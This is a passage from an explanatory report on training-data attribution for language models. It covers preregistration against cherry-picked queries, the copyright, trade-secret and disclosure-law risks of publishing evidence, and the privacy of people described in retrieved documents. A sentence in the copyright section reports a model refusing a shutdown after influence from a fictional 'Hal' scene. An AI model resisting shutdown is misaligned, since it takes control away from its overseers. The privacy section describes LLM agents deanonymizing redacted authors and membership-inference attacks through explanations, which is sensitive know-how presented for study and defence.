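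Machine-learning researchers have tried the same idea. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, hosted a pilot workshop in 2020 at which reviewers judged papers that had an experimental plan but no results. A second workshop, in 2021, seems to have been the last. Its organisers noted that the field still had little experience of preregistration.

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposes a two-part plan. Researchers first fix the question, data and measure of success before they train a model. After developing the model freely, they record its final settings and any changes to the plan before they open the test data.

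Researchers tried preregistration with six PhD students, who had to predict depression in teenagers from a survey. When the researchers asked what the students would do about a disappointing test result, three described going back to the test data in ways that could have made their final figures misleading. The trial was too small to show that preregistration prevents this, but it shows how easily well-meaning researchers can make this mistake.

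A two-part plan would suit attribution, because researchers often can't choose sensible settings until they have seen some scores. They could adjust the method on practice queries, record the settings, then run the method once on new queries.

Some AI researchers already preregister their work. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of the internals of Google's Gemma model, reports the opposite of what it set out to show. That result is easier to believe because the study's plan was fixed in advance. The Cohere study also reached a conclusion its lead author hadn't expected, but the only evidence readers have of this is her own statement. As of late 2026, no attribution study of a language model appears to have preregistered its queries.

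### What the plan must fix

Suppose a developer wants to test whether a model recalls the steps of simple arithmetic problems. Its plan might include these entries:

| Choice | Example of a precise entry | What the developer could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 40 problems of the form (a − b) × c, with whole numbers from 1 to 20 | Show only the queries that worked |
| Completions | The model's most likely token at each step, including wrong answers | Generate new completions until one suits |
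| Model checkpoint | A hash of the parameters | Use whichever saved copy gives the best rankings |
| Candidate set | A Merkle root and the number of documents | Draw another sample |
| Scores | The formula, its settings and any normalisation | Compare several rankings and keep one |
| Cut-off | The top 500 documents | Stop just above an awkward document |
| Judging | Fixed instructions, and judges who don't know the ranks | Change what counts as an answer |
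| Result against the claim | A step of the solution in the top 500 for at least 8 of the 40 queries | Explain away any result |

The last entry has to be a result that could happen. When Ruis and colleagues searched part of their candidate set, they found few solution steps for the slope problems and linear equations. If the whole set contained no steps for a problem, none could have reached the top 500, whatever the model relied on. The developer should therefore use only problems whose steps appear in the candidate set.

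The limit of eight also needs a reason. If steps appeared in the top 500 for 10% of all such problems, a random set of 40 would reach the limit only about 4% of the time. The set would almost certainly reach it if the rate were 55%, which is the share of factual queries whose answers appeared in the top 500 for the Cohere study's smaller model.

Two of Cohere's choices show how much detail an ordinary plan would need. Ruis and colleagues tested each model on 100 questions of each type and kept the types it answered correctly at least 80% of the time. For linear equations, they also used only problems with positive solutions so that the larger model would reach that threshold. These choices are sensible for studying what a model does when it succeeds, and they don't depend on the influence scores. But they limit the conclusion to easy problems, and a plan should list the types the researchers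 rejected.

The second choice was to divide each score by the length of the document's gradient before searching for answers. In the second ranking of the earlier train example, document A, which explains the method, scores 90, and document F, which contains the answer, scores 65. If A's gradient has length 6 and F's has length 2, the division changes their scores to 15 and 32.5, so F moves ahead of A. Cohere's researchers did this to reduce noise, but a developer that saw both rankings before choosing could pick the one it preferred.

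Naming an attribution method in advance still leaves open choices that can change the results. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used an image classifier simple enough to calculate influence accurately instead of estimating it. The rankings still changed when they measured the classifier's raw output instead of its error, or removed a training example instead of giving it extra weight. Rankings based on a single training step were nearly unrelated to those based on the inverse-Hessian formula.

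The plan should also include the rules for dropping queries. Sindlinger and colleagues kept only the facts that their full model got right but the model trained without the relevant sentences didn't. This left 261 of 3,221 facts in their Wikipedia experiment. The rule suits their question, but without a plan, readers can't tell whether researchers chose such a rule before or after seeing the scores.

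### Registering after looking

Psychologists who register a plan usually do so before their data exist. A developer already has its model and corpus, so it could run the whole analysis first and then register only the queries that gave the results it wanted.

Researchers who reuse old data have the same problem. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), a study of peer review, had a registered plan for its main analysis, but the researchers had already examined some of the same data. The paper calls the analysis "pre-specified-but-post-hoc" and notes that a plan can't make used data fresh.

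Timestamps don't solve this. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) lists when each rule was fixed and when the first result appeared. In one case the gap was a minute, because the code was ready and only the rule was missing. The paper acknowledges that this record establishes order but not independence. The record was also kept in the researchers' own repository, where dates can be altered. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) similarly relies on local files and hashes. An outside registry is better evidence of the date, but it can't show what the developer did before registering.

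Developers can at least disclose which results they have already seen. The registration for *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) includes a "foreknowledge statement" that lists the results its researchers already had. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) reports that one run started 77 minutes before registration, against the study's own rules. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording earlier attempts, since a researcher who tried fifteen prompts may have registered the one that gave the expected answer. An attribution plan should list every query the developer has already scored, though readers would have to trust that the list was complete.

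### Letting someone else choose the queries

A better solution is to take the choice of queries away from the developer. Hofman and colleagues describe machine-learning competitions in which an organiser gives everyone the training data but keeps the test answers secret. For attribution, the developer could first commit to its model, candidate set and analysis. Outsiders would then write the prompts, and the developer would have to score all of them.

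The developer shouldn't choose the outsiders who write the questions, because it might pick friendly ones. Critics, however, could write questions so strange that no method could find useful documents for them. The plan should therefore describe the kind of question in advance and allow the developer to reject a question only under a published rule.

The developer could still use private trials to decide what kind of question to invite. If slope problems had given more convincing results than linear equations, it could ask only for slope problems. New slope problems would fairly test a claim about slopes, but they would provide little evidence about reasoning in general.

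When a program can generate the queries, a public random number can replace the outsiders:

1. The developer publishes its plan, the query program and its commitments in an outside registry.
2. The plan names a random number that doesn't exist yet, such as the result of next month's national lottery.
3. After the draw, anyone can run the program with that number and get the same 40 queries.
4. The developer scores all 40 and publishes the results.

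There are 8,000 arithmetic problems of the form in the table. At 80 per pass, a determined developer could score all of them in 100 passes before registering. It would know every result but couldn't choose which 40 came up. If only 5% of the lists looked persuasive, it should expect about two persuasive ones among the 40.

The developer could, however, use those results to pick a favourable cut-off or normalisation. Reporting several of each would make this harder. The developer could also register many plans and reveal only a successful one. If 20 plans each had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 64%. Hofman and colleagues note that two popular registries let researchers keep their plans private until they choose to release them. For attribution, the plan should be public before the draw, along with any others the developer has registered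 for the same model.

*What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026), a study of how AI systems combine familiar parts in new ways, is a partial precedent. Its researchers deposited their protocol, with snapshots in an outside archive, before they generated the random seeds for their experiment. They planned not to look at any results until all sixty runs had finished, but their software evaluated each run as it ended. They also corrected a number in one of their files after seeing results. They disclosed both problems, and readers could judge them because the original plan was available.

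### Publishing the failures

Fixing the queries in advance accomplishes little if the developer can leave out the unsuccessful ones. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), which compares how different AI models represent information, has a table of every preregistered prediction and its outcome. An attribution paper could include a similar table with one row per query.

With a public plan, readers also know how many results to expect. Suppose a developer registers 40 queries and publishes 30, of which 27 support its claim. The success rate among the published queries is 90%, but it falls to 68% if readers count the ten missing queries as failures.

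Developers should remain free to explore results they didn't plan for, as long as they label them. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026) marks each result as confirmatory, exploratory or post hoc (chosen after seeing the result). For two of its studies, the researchers also wrote code that blocked access to the test data unless the plan was on record and unchanged. This check guards well against accidents, but a dishonest developer could remove it.

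A journal could offer a Registered Report for an attribution study, and its promise to publish would make failures less damaging for the researchers. The journal couldn't stop a company from withdrawing the paper, so the company should agree before the draw to release every result. If it later refused, the public plan would show that results were missing.

None of this requires the developer to reveal much of its corpus. A plan with 40 arithmetic prompts, a few pages of rules and some hashes would take up less than a megabyte and needn't contain any training text. If some prompts are copied from training documents, the developer could register salted hashes of them and reveal the text later. Cohere released its prompts and search keywords after its study, so publishing them beforehand would have revealed nothing more about its corpus.

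## Copyright, trade secrecy and disclosure laws: from Google Books to the AI training cases

The documents in an attribution study usually belong to somebody, so a developer that publishes evidence about them takes two separate legal risks. Printing a document's text can itself infringe copyright, because it copies the work. Publishing a title, a web address or a testable hash doesn't copy the work, but it can help the owner prove that the developer copied it earlier, when collecting training data.

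Cutting an excerpt from 400 words to 20 greatly reduces the first risk but hardly affects the second, because 20 words are usually enough to identify a book.

### What readers could see in Google Books

The leading US ruling on short extracts is Authors Guild v. Google, which a federal appeals court decided in 2015. Google had scanned more than 20 million library books, many without the copyright owners' permission, and let anyone search the full text. US law permits some unlicensed copying as "fair use". Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, the amount copied and the effect on the original's market.

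Google displayed its results as snippets, each about an eighth of a page, or three lines of a typical book. As the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2015) explained, a search brought up at most three snippets from any one book. Google also blocked one page in ten and one snippet on every page. With eight snippets to a page, this permanently hid

1 − (0.9 × 7/8) ≈ 0.21

or about a fifth of each book. It showed no snippets at all for works such as cookbooks, where a few lines might be all the reader wanted, and it removed books from snippet view when the owner asked.

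Repeating a search produced the same snippets, so readers had to try new search terms to see more. The authors' lawyers hired researchers to run such searches for weeks. The researchers never recovered as much as 16% of a book, and most of the snippets they found were scattered through the text.

The court ruled that this was fair use because snippets have a different purpose from the book: they help people decide whether they need the book. According to a summary by the Association of Research Libraries, the court thought that knowing a term appears in a book often isn't enough to decide this. The court accepted that Google might cause some lost sales, but it found the collected snippets too "cumbersome, disjointed, and incomplete" to replace the book, as quoted by the U.S. Copyright Office. It expected most lost sales to involve readers looking for a single fact, such as the year Franklin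 Roosevelt caught polio, and copyright doesn't protect facts.

### Printing a 512-token document

The court's reasoning about purpose applies well to attribution evidence, because readers need some of a document's text to judge the developer's interpretation. The appendix of an attribution paper is also unlikely to substitute for a novel.

The amount of text is a bigger problem. At about three-quarters of a word per token, 512 tokens is roughly 380 words, or a page and a half of a paperback. That is about as long as a dozen snippets, and the text is continuous, unlike the researchers' snippets.

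| Source | Typical length | Share that one document copies |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 90,000 words | 0.4% |
| News article | 800 words | 48% |
| Short forum answer | 300 words | All of it |

A printed excerpt from a novel is therefore easier to defend than one from a short web page, which resembles the cookbooks that Google left out. The developer could print only the sentences its argument depends on, but readers would then have to trust that the rest of the document doesn't support a different interpretation.

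The number of excerpts also matters. To check the Cohere study's negative result for one model, auditors would need up to 20,000 documents, or about 7.7 million words. Several documents could come from the same article or book, so the developer should limit how much it prints from each work. Readers of a fixed list can't extract more text by searching again, as Google's users can. Users of a hosted search engine could, so it would need restrictions like Google's.

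The ruling is also a limited precedent. The judges said the case tested the boundaries of fair use, and in 2023 the Supreme Court took a stricter view of uses that share the original's purpose (Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith). No US court appears to have ruled on excerpts in an attribution study. Google had obtained its books from libraries, but a developer that downloaded pirated copies might be liable for the downloads even if it successfully defended its printed excerpts.

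### Quotation and research in the EU

EU copyright law has a list of specific exceptions instead of a general fair use rule, and even very short extracts may need an exception. In Infopaq (2009), the EU's Court of Justice held that copying 11 words can infringe copyright if they express the author's own creativity.

The quotation exception is the most useful one for an attribution paper. The 2001 copyright directive lets member states allow quotation for purposes such as criticism or review, provided the work is already lawfully public and the quotation is no longer than its purpose requires. In 2019, the court added that a quotation should enter a kind of dialogue with the work. A paper that prints a passage and discusses why it might have influenced a completion has a good argument under this rule. The argument is weaker for an online demo that displays hundreds of passages without comment.

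The directive also requires anyone who quotes a work to name the source and author where possible. A developer that relies on this exception to print the text usually has to publish an identifier as well, so it takes both risks.

The exceptions for research are less helpful to companies. The 2001 directive allows use for scientific research only to the extent that a non-commercial purpose justifies it. A 2019 directive lets research organisations copy works for text and data mining and keep the copies to verify their results, but not publish the copies. Companies may also mine text unless the owner has opted out, but they can't keep the copies longer than the mining requires.

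Germany allows something closer to an audit. Non-commercial research organisations there may let individual outsiders access their copies to check the quality of the research. A university could use this rule for its own attribution study, but Cohere and Google couldn't because they are commercial companies.

### How the Anthropic case produced a list of 482,460 books

The second risk has already cost Anthropic a great deal of money. In 2024, three authors sued the company over its use of pirated books. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, but he did not extend this to the pirated copies that Anthropic had downloaded to build a permanent library. The remaining dispute was therefore about which books Anthropic had downloaded, regardless of what the model had learned from them.

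Anthropic had downloaded about seven million files from two pirate collections, LibGen and PiLiMi. The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the criteria for the Works List, which names the books that the settlement covers. A book had to be in the version of either collection that Anthropic downloaded and have an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent. Its owner also had to have registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. After the parties removed duplicates and books that didn't qualify, 482,460 works remained.

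The next steps show that an owner's lawyers can do a lot with a list of titles. The settlement's administrator sent notices to possible owners of 99.98% of the works, using publishers, authors' groups, ISBN records and commercial data. By April 2026, people had claimed 440,490 of the works, or 91.3%.

The court gave its final approval on 20 July 2026. Anthropic will pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work before fees. US law normally allows between $750 and $150,000 per infringed work if the owner chooses fixed damages instead of proving a loss. For the whole list, that is a range of

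482,460 × $750 ≈ $362 million to 482,460 × $150,000 ≈ $72 billion

which helps explain why a company that had won on training would settle over its downloads.

The settlement releases Anthropic from claims that it pirated and copied the listed books in the past. It doesn't release claims about the model's outputs or about anything Anthropic does from 25 August 2025 onward. Attribution evidence is about outputs, so a copyright owner might still want to use it in court.

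However, a high influence score doesn't prove that an output infringes copyright, because the owner would also have to show that the output copied protected expression. The science-fiction scene about a computer named Hal influenced Anthropic's model to refuse a shutdown, but a scene can influence a refusal that repeats none of its wording.

### Inspecting OpenAI's training data

Owners who don't have a list can ask a court to let them examine the training data. The writers who sued in Tremblay v. OpenAI obtained this access. Under a 2024 protocol, their lawyers and experts could examine the data in a secure room, on a computer with no internet connection, but couldn't bring recording devices.

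*The New York Times* and other publishers had similar access in their own suit against OpenAI. Their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching when OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased some of the results in November 2024. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but without the original file names and folders.

An inspector can establish that a work is in the training corpus much better than a reader of a paper can. But Shen and colleagues warn that inspectors without technical training might search only for exact wording and miss typos, paraphrases or translations. Confidentiality rules also prevent inspectors from publishing most of what they find, so their work does little to help readers check an attribution claim.

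Even when a company has to list the works it used, the list may be incomplete, which is the recall problem again. At a hearing in September 2026, plaintiffs pointed out that Meta had disclosed only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period. The judge said it seemed "rather fanciful" that Meta had used no others, according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*, but that suspicion doesn't identify any missing titles.

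US courts haven't settled whether developers need permission to train on copyrighted works, and by early December 2026 no federal appeals court had decided whether training a generative model is fair use. Two days after Alsup's ruling in 2025, another California judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta because 13 authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. He thought such training would be illegal in many other cases. In June 2026 the authors asked for permission to appeal, citing conflicting rulings (Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*). Anthropic's settlement sets no precedent (The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement*).

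### Deciding whether to publish identifiers

In a US lawsuit, a copyright owner can use a company's own publications as evidence against it. If a developer names a book in a published list of influential documents, it will struggle to deny having had a copy.

How a developer obtained a book may matter more than the book's title. Judge Alsup ruled that Anthropic could buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans. If other judges agree, a developer that bought its books faces much less legal risk from naming them than one that downloaded the same titles from LibGen. A web address with a crawl date reveals more than a title, because the site's owner can check whether the site had opted out of data mining by that date.

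The cost also depends on how many works the developer names. US courts count damages by work, so five excerpts from one novel count once. Ten identifiers for ten different registered books would expose the developer to between $7,500 and $1.5 million if it had infringed all of them. Now suppose the developer publishes identifiers for 5 million candidate documents, and 1% of them come from different registered books that it copied illegally. At the price Anthropic paid, this would cost

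50,000 × $3,000 = $150 million

The longer list would help auditors much more with selection and coverage, but few companies would publish it at that price.

Secrecy can also prolong a developer's exposure to copyright claims. US copyright owners generally have three years to sue from the time they discover the infringement or reasonably should have. Publishing a list of training documents could start that period, whereas undisclosed use may be revealed in a lawsuit many years later. A developer whose training documents are licensed or out of copyright can publish the documents' identifiers with little legal risk.

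If a developer has the rights to only some of the documents in its corpus, it could name those and withhold the rest. For each withheld document, it could still print the rank, score and general category, with a salted hash that a court or trusted auditor could check later. It shouldn't delete the withheld documents from the ranking, because readers wouldn't know that anything was missing.

### What the EU and California already require

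Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's template for these summaries, published in July 2025, covers the size and type of the data, the main public datasets, and general descriptions of licensed, user and synthetic data. For text collected from the web, developers must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content they took from them (smaller companies can list fewer). They must also explain how they respected opt-outs and removed illegal content.

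Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative systems released since the start of 2022. According to the text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that addresses 12 topics. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number and types of data points, and whether the data include copyrighted or personal material. Developers must also say when they collected the data and whether they cleaned it. Some security, aviation and defence systems are exempt.

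An earlier version of the law would have required a description of each dataset. The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup thinks the change suggests that legislators wanted to protect developers' choice of data from competitors. But the firm argues that one collective summary would probably defeat the law's purpose, because readers couldn't tell from a list of sources which source supplied which dataset.

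Most large developers have posted some form of disclosure. Shen and colleagues found that OpenAI's summary was short and general, and that Google disclosed that its datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic's summary was the most detailed, but none was specific enough for an author to learn whether a developer had used her book.

### How little the summaries help an auditor

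| Check | EU template | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The largest web domains and main public datasets, but no individual pages | Sources or owners of datasets |
| Computation | Nothing | Nothing |
| Selection | Nothing | Nothing |
| Coverage | The size of the data, in very wide bands | The number of data points, in general ranges |
| Interpretation | General types of content | General types of data points |

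The list of domains is the most useful item here. If a developer says that an encyclopedia page influenced a completion, an auditor can at least confirm that the developer collected text from that encyclopedia. But a small website, such as the pest-control company's in the Cohere study, might not be among the largest 10%, so its absence from the list would not show that the developer never collected its text.

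The template's size bands give only a rough idea of what share of a corpus a candidate set represents. The middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so a candidate set of 2.5 billion tokens, like Cohere's, could be the whole corpus or only 1/4,000 of it.

Shen and colleagues argue that these laws fall short of their own goals, which did not include supporting attribution research. Neither law gives copyright owners a way to ask whether a particular work is in the training data. An auditor would also need a way to ask this to establish that the work is there.

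Shen and colleagues also identify a problem with enforcement. AB 2013 doesn't assign enforcement to an agency or set its own penalties. The state would probably have to enforce it through a general unfair competition law, which caps penalties at $2,500 per violation. But a full disclosure could give copyright owners evidence for a much larger claim, so it may be cheaper for a developer to break the disclosure law than to obey it.

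Over-reporting is another way to comply without telling readers much. When US law began requiring sesame labels, some food companies started listing sesame as an ingredient in more products, because the law hardly penalised this. A developer could similarly list thousands of sources it barely used, and an auditor would not know which ones mattered.

A California bill, AB 412, would go further by requiring developers to document the copyrighted material they used and to let owners find out whether their work was included (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)*, 2026). Alajaji (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that copyright is a federal matter and that owners can already sue. On 3 August 2026, senators moved the bill to the suspense file, where they hold costly bills for a later decision (LegiScan, *CA AB412*).

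### xAI's case for secrecy

xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, sued California in December 2025 to block AB 2013. It argues that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. US law can treat such a secret as property, which the government can't take without compensation. xAI also argues that the law is too vague and that it violates free speech by forcing companies to disclose information.

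A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had described its own too abstractly. According to PPC Land (2026), xAI acknowledged that many companies' datasets overlap but did not say what distinguished its own. The judge saw a "distinct possibility" that the free-speech claim would succeed, but that wasn't enough to block the law.

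xAI appealed, and the judges heard the case on 18 November. They still hadn't published a decision ten days later, so developers must continue to comply (Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). At the hearing, one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. xAI says that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals which data to collect.

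*xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) argues that a high-level summary is unlikely to reveal a real secret. If xAI had invented a better way to filter data, for example, it could say that it filters its data without explaining how. AB 2013 has no exception for trade secrets, though. Hattingh acknowledges that giving the information to regulators instead of the public might satisfy some of the public's interest.

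The Center for AI and Digital Policy objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that xAI is claiming secrecy over personal data and copyrighted works that it got from other people. This is persuasive for individual works, since xAI can't make somebody else's novel its own secret, but less persuasive for the choice of works, which may have taken many expensive experiments. In the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), critics argue that a few large companies control what the public can learn about AI systems, and that accurate disclosures help people decide which ones to use.

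The critics have the better argument about AB 2013 because the summaries it requires are so general. But attribution evidence as detailed as a complete list of documents would show competitors how a company chose its corpus, and no later court order could make that information secret again.

### Text, identifiers, hashes and scores

| Item | Does publishing it copy a work? | Could it help an owner prove use? | What competitors could learn |
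|---|---|---|---|
| A few printed documents | Yes | Yes | Very little |
| Identifiers for the candidate set | No | Yes | The mixture of sources |
| Plain hashes of the candidate set | No | Yes, if the owner has the exact text | Which known texts the developer kept |
| Salted hashes or a Merkle root | No | Only once the developer reveals the text and salt | The number of documents, at most |
| Scores without labels | No | Not by themselves | How concentrated the influence is |
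| Scores with source labels | No | Possibly, for a named source | Which sources affect which abilities |

Printed text is the only item that creates a new copy. Printing a few passages with commentary carries a modest copyright risk in the US and a trade secret risk close to zero. Releasing 20,000 documents is riskier on both counts, because it could reproduce many short works in full and would show competitors how the developer cleaned and divided its pages.

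Identifiers avoid the copying but make it easy for owners to recognise their work. Links can also create a problem in the EU, where the Court of Justice ruled in GS Media (2016) that someone who links to an illegal copy for profit is presumed to know that it is illegal. A developer should therefore never publish the address of a pirated file, even as evidence.

A plain hash of an original file can be more damaging to a developer than a title. LibGen catalogues its books by file hash, and a pirated scan will almost never have the same hash as an e-book from a shop. If the developer's hash matched the pirated file's, the copyright owner could show which copy the developer had used, and in the Anthropic case the source of the copies was decisive. A hash of 512 cleaned tokens is less revealing, because the same words could come from any edition.

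Salted hashes prevent strangers from testing guesses, but a court can still order the developer to hand over the salts and the text. A developer that destroyed the salts to avoid this could face penalties for destroying evidence, and would no longer be able to prove anything with its hashes.

Scores without source labels carry the least legal risk. They contain no copied material, and an owner can't identify a book from a column of 5 million numbers. Once the developer adds source labels, the scores may be more useful to competitors than the list of documents. A company deciding which data to license would want a figure like the Cohere study's StackExchange result for every source and ability.

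The developer could reduce this risk by using a few broad labels, such as "code" and "encyclopedia", and publishing them only for the queries in its paper. Readers could then check the paper's main claims about sources without learning which websites the developer considers most valuable.

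## Personal data in retrieved documents, hashes and scores

A developer with permission to print every document in its ranking can still harm the people those documents describe. Suppose a user asks a model about electric-shock feelings after stopping an antidepressant, and the model suggests going back on the drug and cutting the dose slowly. The top-ranked document is this invented forum post:

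1. I'm Dana Whitlock and I work nights at the only pharmacy in Millbrook.
2. I stopped taking sertraline in March after six years.
3. Whenever I moved my eyes, I felt an electric shock in my head.
4. My doctor put me back on it and then cut the dose slowly.

The developer wants to show that the model learned this advice from patients' stories and not from medical leaflets. Printing the post could reveal Dana's treatment to her employer. The post's web address would lead readers to her profile and other posts, and a Common Crawl locator would lead them to a saved copy even if she had deleted the original.

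A plain hash of a post would let anyone with a copy check whether the developer had used it. This matters little if the corpus is a general web crawl, but if a clinic's records were used for fine-tuning, a match would reveal that someone had been a patient there.

### Removing names doesn't hide the author

Deleting the name "Dana Whitlock" from a document may not prevent identification if the text still says that the person works nights at the only pharmacy in Millbrook. Very few people fit that description, and AI systems that search the web are good at following such clues.

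Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, measured how good. They generated 822 interviews about work from public information on real people, removed direct identifiers, and asked AI models to name each person. The best models managed this for about 48% of the interviews. Wen and Li then altered 143 interviews that at least one model had already solved:

| Change to the interview | Characters changed | Average identified by 12 model set-ups | Identified by the best one |
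|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Software masks names, places and similar details | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| The same, then a paraphrase | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| A trained model picks passages to remove | 2.64% | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| Plausible false details replace true ones | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |

These rates are too high to apply to the general public, because the people studied had all described themselves online and the 143 interviews were known to be solvable. The ranking of the methods is more informative. Masking software looks for fixed categories such as names and places, but a job description combined with a date can identify someone without including a name or a place.

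Replacing personal details with false ones worked best on average, but it is a poor choice for attribution evidence. Readers would be judging a document that the model never trained on, and the false details could identify an innocent person, such as a pharmacist in another town.

A single forum post gives away less than a long interview, unless readers can find the author's other posts. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, gave an AI agent summaries of what 338 people had written on the forum Hacker News, without their names or personal links. The agent correctly identified 67% of them, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each search cost between $1 and $4. (All 338 had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, so they were probably easier to find than most users.)

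Partly redacted text can still identify people. Anthropic released 1,250 partly redacted interviews in December 2025. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published works, and in some cases to one person.

### How well automatic detection works

A developer that wants to release 20,000 documents can't study each one closely, so it would need software to find the personal details. Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, tested several tools on patient descriptions from medical exam questions. They assumed an attacker knew three facts about a patient, worded differently from the original, and wanted to find that patient's record.

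With unredacted text, the attacker found the right record 92% of the time. That rate fell only to 79% after Microsoft's commercial redaction tool processed the records, and to 70% after a language model removed personal details and paraphrased the text. Neither method damaged the content much. A model that used the descriptions to answer the exam questions scored 67% with either redacted version and 69% with the originals.

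Xin and colleagues also generated new records under differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one person's data can affect the published output. This hid far more, but the exam score fell to 42%, slightly below the 44% the model achieved with no patient description. The generated records would also be useless as attribution evidence because they aren't documents from the corpus.

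In Wen and Li's experiment, a model trained on records of how earlier attacks had succeeded found only 52% of the text that a larger model had marked as risky. A developer should therefore use software for a first pass, then have an AI agent try to identify the author from the redacted text before publishing it.

### What remains for the auditor

Each way of protecting Dana removes something an auditor could use:

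| What the developer publishes | Can readers judge the interpretation? | Can they match it to a committed hash? |
|---|---|---|
| The post with names replaced | Yes, almost as well as with the original | No |
| A paraphrase | Only if they trust the paraphrase | No |
| A salted hash | No | Only if they later receive the text and salt |
| Sentences 2 to 4, with a salted hash of sentence 1 | Yes | Yes, for the three printed sentences |

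If the developer replaces the names, readers can still see that the post is a patient's story and that it contains the advice. An auditor with the model's parameters could calculate a score for the edited post, but it wouldn't exactly match the published score, because the gradient depends on every token.

A paraphrase is weaker evidence because the developer could bring the wording closer to the model's answer, even by accident. "Her doctor recommended tapering the drug" sounds more like general advice than sentence 4 does. A paraphrase also can't show whether the model copied any phrases. The developer could ask a trusted auditor to compare the paraphrase with the original.

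A salted hash tells readers nothing about the content, but it still commits the developer to the original post.

Deleting Dana's name would break the match with a hash of the whole post, as with Cohere's redacted passages. If each sentence is hashed separately, the others can still be checked. Before calculating any scores, the developer adds a different salt to each of the post's four sentences, hashes them, and combines the hashes into a Merkle root. It later prints sentences 2 to 4 with their salts, but only the hash of sentence 1. An auditor can hash the three printed sentences, add the hash of sentence 1 and recompute the root. This proves that the printed sentences are unchanged and shows where one is missing.

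The auditor still can't tell why the developer withheld the first sentence. The sentence might be "This is what the leaflet told me to do", which would undermine the developer's conclusion. Hashing each word separately would let the developer withhold just "Dana Whitlock", "pharmacy" and "Millbrook" and reveal the rest, making it harder to hide unfavorable evidence. With a 32-byte salt for each word, a 380-word document would need about 12 kilobytes of salts.

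### When an explanation reveals the training data

Besides exposing a record's text, attribution can reveal that the record was in the training data. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) studied this risk in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*. They considered a service that explains each of a model's decisions by returning the most influential training records, much as an attribution paper prints its top documents. An attacker can submit a person's record, and if the explanation includes that same record, the attacker knows for certain that the model was trained on it.

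They tested this on simple two-way classifiers, using three datasets: census records, hospital records, and photographs of dogs and fish. They measured influence exactly, by retraining without each record in turn.

| Dataset | Training records | Revealed when the service returns 1 record | 5 records | 10 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 2,000 | 10% | 21% | 28% |
| Dogs and fish | 1,800 | 16% | 24% | 28% |
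| Hospital | 2,000 | 33% | 63% | 75% |

Unusual records were often more exposed. With five records returned, the attack revealed every hospital patient under ten, who made up only 0.2% of the data, or about four children in each run. Pictures of birds in the dog and fish collection were also much more exposed than average. The researchers suggest that models tend to memorise unusual examples instead of fitting them into a general pattern.

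Being in a minority didn't always increase the risk. In the census data, the attack revealed 40% of Asian and Pacific Islander people's records, but only 16% of Black people's records and 1% of records of people under 20. Hardly anyone under 20 had a high income, so the classifier could predict their incomes from age alone, without memorising individual records.

Shokri and colleagues also tried to recover whole datasets. Random queries kept returning the same few influential records, so they designed queries on which the records already found would have no influence. This recovered 1,790 of the 1,800 photographs, but less than 5% of the census and hospital records. The method can find roughly as many records as each record has features, and the photographs had 2,048 features while the other records had little more than 100.

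A language model trained on billions of documents is a very different target. In one of the experiments, more records were revealed as the dataset grew, but they made up a smaller share of it. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 attacks that exploit explanations and lists only one that uses influence on training records. That attack requires access that normally only the model's owner has. Nobody appears to have tried such an attack on a language model.

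The attack also depends on choosing the queries. Readers of a finished paper can't choose them, but outsiders could if the developer tried to prevent cherry-picking by letting them write the prompts. Someone could then paste in a stranger's post and see whether it was the top result. The developer should reject prompts copied from existing text, or generate the prompts with a public program.

According to *WaKA* (2024), attackers can often tell more easily that a record was in the training data if it has high self-influence, meaning a strong effect on the model's error on that same record. Readers would need a file of gradient lengths to repeat the Cohere study's re-ranking. Because self-influence depends on a document's gradient, that file might point attackers to the most exposed people if it also identified the documents, for example with plain hashes.

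### Adding noise to scores

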